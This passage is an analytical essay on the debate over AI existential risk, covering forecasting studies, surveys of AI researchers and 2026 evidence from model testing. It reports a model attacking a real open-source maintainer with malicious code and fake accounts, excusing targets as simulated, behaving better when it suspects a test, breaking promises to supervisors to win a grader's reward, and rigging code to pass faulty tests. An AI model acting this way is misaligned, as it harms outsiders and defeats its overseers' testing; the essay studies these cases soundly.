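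The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also did assigned reading and questioned outside experts.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The debate caused little of this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

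The definition of catastrophe was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy of under a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. It excluded permanent machine rule over a large and productive human population, although that would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. The two sides' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

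The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For six of these events, the table gives each group's median estimates of how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
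|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% |
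| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question about METR did the most to bring the groups together, but its effect was small. The organisers calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that change would come from the concerned group lowering their estimates slightly if METR found nothing. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1 per cent.

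This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think they are likely to learn something alarming soon. If they gave a 20 per cent chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, their current estimate would have to be at least 0.2 per cent.

Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Each side also mainly trusted its own kind of authority. If the alignment researchers had become less worried, the concerned would have lowered their estimate from 25 to 6 per cent, while the sceptics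 would not have changed theirs.

Some of the sceptics still saw themselves as concerned about the risk. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying is 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both are far too high. People with very different estimates can agree about what to do if both estimates are high enough to justify action.

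### Which of the questions have been settled

Most of these questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics seems to have been answered already. The list of qualifying problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A panel would still have to agree that AI supplied the key pieces, which seems very likely.

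The sceptics had given this event, the most famous of AI's recent achievements, a 20 per cent chance, while the concerned had given it only 10 per cent. The sceptics' better forecast counts against the view that they have lost credibility. Both groups had also said in advance that the event would barely change their estimates of the risk. If anything, the concerned expected it to make them slightly less worried.

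Two of the five alignment researchers have since spoken publicly. In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Neither appears to have halved his estimate, though there is still time for that to happen.

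The models that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 come closest to meeting the conditions of the question about METR, but that question also requires models to be able to acquire resources and copy themselves outside the laboratory. Another question in the study was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking without instructions. The sceptics gave this a 5 per cent chance and the concerned 30 per cent. The hacking has happened, but the answer also depends on what the developers did about it. If the answer to either question turns out to be yes, it will be much stronger evidence than the mathematics, because the sceptics had said it would make them more worried.

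### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. In one version of the main question, it asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

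Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took existential risk for granted and few respondents would analyse the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about existential risk.

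In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This answers the charge of bias well. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, about one in thirteen of the researchers invited would still put the risk at 5 per cent or more. But Grace's evidence also supports Dietterich's other complaint. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, that figure probably doesn't reflect much analysis.

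AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026. 1,580 conference authors took part, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, as Alexander reports, and 72 per cent wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority. It is unclear whether concern had risen, because one wording of the question in the 2023 survey had already produced a median of 10 per cent. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher also expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem. Anyone who dismisses sceptics because they underestimated progress should, to be consistent, also discount these researchers' estimates of the danger.

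### Where the 3 per cent comes from

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which only 3 per cent of respondents wrote about existential risk when asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the people invited.

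More than 3 per cent of AI researchers may worry about extinction, since a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 95 per cent chance of widespread disinformation could sensibly name disinformation. No single worry came up very often in this survey. The most frequent, malicious use, appeared in 10.6 per cent of answers, bias in 4.5 per cent and privacy in 4 per cent, which doesn't mean that the other 96 per cent of researchers don't care about privacy.

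The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put another 4 per cent in a separate category, "alignment and control", although losing control of AI is one of the main ways it could cause an existential catastrophe. The team's article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story".

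The two surveys are compatible because AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, while O'Donovan's team asked what worries people most. Answers to such questions can differ even when the same people give them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among 24 risks when experts named their top three concerns for the next five years, but only twentieth by severity.

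O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, since this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. The objection has some force. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), small changes of wording can produce quite different answers in such surveys, and experts disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

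Still, their own survey is good evidence about priorities. Extinction was not the main concern of most researchers, and 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. A person can believe that and still want more caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

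Some of the disagreement among researchers may come from ignorance of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21 per cent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bengio's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the study of 22 people learned the arguments thoroughly and remained sceptical.

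Grace argues that the surveys disprove the old assumption that nobody who worked on AI was worried about existential risk, though she does not claim that the researchers' numbers are reliable forecasts. The surveys matter for the burden of proof because a sceptic can no longer presume that the experts see nothing to worry about. But by 2023, before most of the recent gains in capability, the surveys had already shown that some experts were worried.

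### Whether a good record on progress carries over to danger

Predicting how quickly AI will improve seems to require different knowledge from predicting whether it will kill everyone, just as someone who correctly predicted in 1990 that most people would soon carry a mobile phone may know little about whether phones cause brain tumours. The study of 22 people supports this distinction between the two AI questions. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned gave 88 per cent. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

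The sceptics' low estimates depended partly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. The argument about credibility is strongest on timing, because if superforecasters have so far expected AI to progress much too slowly, they have reason to doubt this four-century gap too.

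A mistake about timing can explain only part of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. If a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent now thought it ten times as likely that AI could displace humans before 2100, and changed nothing else, that estimate would rise to 1.2 per cent, still far below the concerned group's 20 per cent. The rest of the disagreement is about what goals such an AI would have and whether people could stop it. Wrong forecasts of benchmark scores are not evidence about either question.

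Scoring the forecasts cannot settle who was right about catastrophe. If one happens, there may be nobody left to score them. If none has happened by 2100, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent and the concerned group 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so even 77 years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics only slightly.

Forecasts about harm and loss of control would be a better guide than forecasts about mathematics, and some of them can be scored within a few years. The study's concerned participants put the chance of AI causing a large disaster by 2030 at 17 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 3 per cent. Such a disaster would favour the concerned by a factor of nearly six, and its absence would favour the sceptics by a factor of about 1.2. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust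 in someone's forecasts for 2100. Accuracy should presumably count for more if the 2030 forecasts were about what AI does to people than if they were about the problems it can solve.

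## What misbehaviour in current systems is evidence of

What AI systems do when they have a chance to misbehave is better evidence about whether a powerful AI would be misaligned than their progress in mathematics, which has little bearing on the question. In 2026 several systems misbehaved when they had the chance, and people disagree about what follows from this.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

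A model's propensity to misbehave is harder to measure than its capabilities. Researchers can measure a capability by telling a model to do something and seeing whether it succeeds. To measure a propensity, they have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without telling it to, preferably in a setting that it can't recognise as a test, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem".

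One example shows that a behaviour can occur, but to show how often it would, researchers also have to count the times it didn't, in situations that resemble the ones people care about. Anthropic describes its simulations from the summer of 2026 as showing what turns up when researchers "actively look for" misalignment. That is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are in general, because it concentrates on cases where they are likely to appear.

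Good behaviour is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is mildly reassuring, but even 300 runs without sabotage would be compatible with a true rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a model given a million similar jobs a day would sabotage 10,000 of them.

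### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge that required them to extract a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the search that followed found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations unconnected with the exercise.

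AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only the alertness of individuals had prevented it.

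Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. It was still trying to solve the challenge, which was very hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

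Mythos 5 also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An actor who fires a real gun believing it is a prop has made a terrible mistake but is not a murderer. If Mythos 5 similarly believed that its targets were fictional, the incident is better evidence about its judgement than about its aims.

### What happened when AISI replayed it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model working on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also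 asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

Once the summary contained about four of these facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would. But when Järviniemi and colleagues let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 facts added. With a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" included, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three worrying. The other 22 suggest that an order influenced Mythos 5 much more than the information that it was about to harm someone.

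Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task, so the excuse about the prop gun is only partly convincing.

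The team tested eight other models in 100 different simulated challenges to see whether they would do the same. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
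| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's propensities might have attacked, and the two later OpenAI models did attack more often. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is harder to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

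Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether training made the later models behave better or whether the models behaved well because they had become better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

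### Misaligned goals, a faulty product or a bad test

People concerned about existential risk see incidents like this as an early sign of misaligned goals. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* stresses that the models AISI tested had been through alignment training and still did not do what their developers intended. There is no sign that Mythos 5 sought power for its own sake. It did not try to break out of its test environment into AISI's other systems, and everything it did seems to have served the task. But Bengio's argument requires only that a system pursuing an ordinary goal would find harmful actions useful along the way, as happened here.

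This is a problem for LeCun's argument that engineers have no reason to build in a drive to dominate, since nobody gave Mythos 5 a drive to deceive software maintainers either. He could reply that the attack failed and the next models were better, which is how he expects engineering to go.

Timnit Gebru, who considers talk of existential threat a diversion, rejects the idea that such a system has gone rogue. In Wired in September 2026, she compared AI failures to a bridge collapse, after which people ask who built and approved the bridge and nobody blames the bridge itself. In the July incident, people at Anthropic trained the model, and people at AISI connected it to the internet without watching it as it worked. AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

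Gebru is right about who is responsible, but a bridge collapse can be somebody's fault and still be evidence that similar bridges are dangerous. Engineers would normally inspect those bridges. Testing a model can be less reliable than inspecting a bridge, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A fault in which a system pursues its task in ways its developers never intended is also what people mean by misalignment. Someone could therefore accept Gebru's view of the incident and be just as worried about more capable systems.

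Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gave a less alarming explanation in October 2026, attributing this kind of behaviour to the way people set up the tests. Much about AISI's tests supports this. AISI removed the safeguards, opened access to the internet, set a task that was sometimes impossible as written and never ruled out social engineering. None of this describes how the public uses Claude. The effect of the "DO NOT ATTACK" section also suggests that one clear instruction might have prevented most of the misbehaviour.

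But the set-up can't explain the attacks on its own, because most of the other models that faced the same 100 simulated challenges rarely or never went through with one. Something about Mythos 5 must account for the difference between 60 per cent and 8. The set-up is also less unusual than it sounds. People who use AI agents at work also give them long, difficult jobs and an internet connection, and don't list everything that is forbidden. In August 2026 AISI knew of no clear case of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic does mention a somewhat related case that wasn't part of a test, though it is a single anecdote. After the volunteer maintainer of a well-known software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

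### Lessons from a chimp

Kaplan's suspicion has a more systematic precedent. A year before the incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also work at AISI, criticised research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers were thrilled, and some thought they would soon talk to animals. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting it. In Nim's longest sequence, it used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Nobody had asked how often an ape that signed more or less at random would produce something as apt as "water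 bird".

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming and describes its results in exaggerated terms. GPT-4 had a researcher's help in the much-repeated story that it hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for robots. The researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work at all costs and to let itself be shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

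They do not conclude that AI is safe. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Some safety researchers reply that part of this work doesn't need a control group. If a company says that its model always follows certain rules, a single clear violation refutes that claim, however hard the violation was to produce. This seems right, but such a violation shows only that the behaviour can occur. Predicting what AI will do in the world also requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs without so much encouragement, and Summerfield and colleagues are right that much of the earlier research could not establish this.

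Several of the criticisms don't apply to the July incident. Nobody had written a scenario that invited the model to play a villain, the maintainer was real, and AISI reported how many runs did and did not go wrong. At least one criticism still applies, because a task that looks impossible puts the same sort of pressure on a model as an order to succeed at all costs. The replays are better evidence, because Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model knew, compared the results and ran other models under the same conditions. Summerfield and colleagues dislike mentalistic terms such as "motivated reasoning", but Järviniemi and colleagues use the phrase for a pattern they measured, in which the model's errors all pointed the same way and were more frequent than in less capable Anthropic models.

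### Two controlled studies

Some more recent work builds the comparison into the experiment. During training, developers often use an automatic grader to score a model's answers, and the scores shape the model's later behaviour. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model would behave the same way in either case, so its behaviour can't show which it has learned.

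Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

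For a version from late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded success broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference due to beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

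This is much better evidence about propensity than a striking transcript, because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leaders. It also shows why good behaviour can be misleading, since someone who had seen only the 9 per cent figure would have thought the model fairly honest. The study is weaker evidence about the models people use, which do get safety training. A model that aims for good marks is also not trying to take over, but Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do when no grader is present, or when it could gain control of the grading process.

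Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a more mundane kind of cheating. He gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code rigged to pass it. His 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents in total, each a separate copy of one of a handful of models.

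In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions, 94 per cent of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test instead in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

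The same model, given the same instructions, rarely cheated alone but nearly always copied an accepted cheat. If Vaid's result holds for other kinds of work, a company that tests its models one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

Part of the increase may reflect capability, though. The other agents learned from a teammate's cheat both that the system tolerated cheating and how to do it. Vaid tried to separate these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. When he added a line saying an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The apparent permission clearly mattered, but most agents copied the cheat even without it.

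Other results are more encouraging. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a new problem. Vaid notes that he planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating on such tasks is far from catastrophic, but the study counts against the idea that a model has one fixed level of honesty that a laboratory can measure and certify.

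### A result that favours the sceptics

Whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon is a question about capability, and the results of the best experiment on it favoured the sceptics.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks representing the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best language models of the time, with the safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks.

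By then, AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests. Despite those scores, a novice with a chatbot could not do the laboratory work, at least that summer. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

The trial was less conclusive than it sounds, because the tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the rates they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI. There were also hints of a benefit. People with AI got further through the procedures, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

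The result may not apply to the models of late 2026. One obstacle was that the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Another was that novices lacked manual skills and didn't know what to ask, which a better model might not fix so easily. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. Even if the result is out of date, the trial shows that researchers have to measure this kind of danger in a laboratory. Sceptics who cite it should want someone to repeat it with current models.

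### How each side can protect itself from evidence

If Opus 5.5's successor behaves perfectly in every test, someone who is worried about AI can say that it has learned to hide its real aims. If it attacks another software project, a sceptic can say that this was a bug, or that the testers provoked it. Either explanation could be true, but if people can use such explanations whatever happens, their view fits every result and so gets no support from any of them.

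To be consistent, an observer who would raise their estimate that a model is misaligned if it attacked in a test has to lower that estimate if it doesn't attack. Suppose the observer's initial estimate is 30 per cent, and they expect a misaligned model to attack half the time and an aligned one to attack by mistake a tenth of the time. Their estimate should rise to 68 per cent if the model attacks and fall to 19 per cent if it doesn't.

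Now suppose the observer decides that a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave just as well as an aligned one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the estimate should stay at 30 per cent whether the model behaves well or badly. Concealment is a reason to disregard the test, but good behaviour would be evidence of misalignment only if misaligned models behaved better than aligned ones.

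The July incident is therefore poor evidence of skilful concealment. A model hiding its aims from AISI would be unlikely to create fake accounts to attack strangers during an AISI test. The incident instead supports the worry that models will openly do harmful things to finish a job.

Likewise, sceptics who dismiss Mythos 5's 60 per cent as an artefact of the simulated challenges can't cite Opus 5.5's zero on the same challenges as proof that developers are solving the problem.

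Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has described the situation as simulated. Their reason is that Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when it was attacking a real person. The rule could seem to count against the model no matter what, and it would be harder to defend for a model that described situations as simulated only when they were.

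### What to predict in advance

The best protection against this is for people to say beforehand what they expect. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did so by naming events that would change their minds, and the same approach would work for explanations of misbehaviour.

If Kaplan is right, the behaviour should nearly disappear in every model once testers give clear instructions and solvable tasks, and it should stay very rare in ordinary use. The evidence so far is mixed. A clear prohibition prevented the behaviour most of the time, but 16 facts about the maintainer made no difference. Some evidence also suggests that the behaviour is rare. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models had acted on real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for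 signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. But most of those runs may have offered little opportunity or incentive to misbehave.

If the problem is an ordinary product fault, developers should be able to find its cause and fix it. The fix should hold in situations they did not train for and in later models. A fault that returns in a new form with each more capable model would suggest that nobody had understood it.

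Anyone who attributes misbehaviour to misaligned goals has to specify those goals. If Mythos 5's goal was to complete its task, it should misbehave more as tasks get harder, stop once it has succeeded and usually obey a direct order. If it wanted power or its own survival, it should gather access and resources that the task doesn't need, and continue after the task is over. AISI's observations fit the first description much better. That should somewhat reassure people who feared the second, but a far more capable system that would do almost anything to complete a task could still be extremely dangerous.

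The clearest prediction to test concerns the newer models. Researchers could try to build a test like AISI's that Opus 5.5 can't tell from ordinary work. If training has really improved its behaviour, it should still almost never attack. If it has mainly learned to recognise tests, its attack rate should rise, perhaps towards Mythos 5's. Suppose a sceptic gives a 90 per cent chance to the rate staying below 5 per cent, while someone more worried gives it 50 per cent. A rate below 5 per cent would then favour the sceptic's view by a factor of 1.8, and a higher rate would favour the worried person's by a factor of 5. The sceptic would probably be right, but would lose more credibility than the worried person if wrong.

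## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think people should spend less time asking what Mythos 5's behaviour means for future AI, whatever the answer, because AI is already hurting people. Their distraction claim is that concern about existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

A much-cited version appeared in June 2023, within weeks of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the scientific journal, made two complaints. Talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. (This was the editorial that Price answered with his rule about high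 stakes and low bars.)

### Four complaints in one

The claim has at least four versions, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

One argument is about public attention. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and her examples include data centres and military AI. She says this is true whatever the executives believe, so her claim is about the effect of the talk rather than anyone's intentions.

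Another version is about money and talent. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone says AI will kill everyone. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour similarly reads the warnings as a claim by insiders that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

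Timnit Gebru's main concern is regulation. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says technology leaders call faulty and unreliable products superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry ends up controlling the rules that are supposed to control it.

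In an interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru also claims that the companies intend their warnings as a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She links the recent warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and their wish for defence contracts.

Concern about extinction could draw attention away from present harms even if everyone who voices it is sincere. Companies might also be raising extinction to change the subject, but without success.

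Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate about AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so he is not neutral. But they ask the right questions, which critics rarely work through.

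### What the claim would prove

If concern about extinction does distract people from present harms, that is a reason to talk about extinction less, but it isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely. Similarly, a town council that spends every meeting on earthquakes may neglect its schools, but that neglect doesn't show that the town is safe from earthquakes.

Drawing attention away from present harms affects whether a precaution is worth taking, because any resulting damage counts against it. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of losing 1,000 units of value but use up 1 unit itself. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. If the publicity needed to get it adopted also lets present harms worsen by 4 units, the total loss is 5 and the threshold rises to 1 per cent. A danger sceptic who puts the risk at 0.9 per cent should then oppose a precaution they would otherwise have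 supported. Someone who puts the risk at 22.5 per cent expects the precaution to save 112.5 units, so they should oppose it only if the distraction does more than a hundred times as much damage as the 1 unit the precaution uses up. If the publicity instead helped people deal with present harms, the threshold would fall.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides talk past each other. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see almost any attention to it as a waste, while someone who agrees with Hubinger that it is above 10 per cent within a decade will see that attention as a response to an emergency. Calling the risk a distraction usually presupposes that it matters less than the problems people are neglecting, and whether it does is a large part of what the two sides dispute. The claim can therefore do little to persuade anyone who doesn't already think the risk is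 small.

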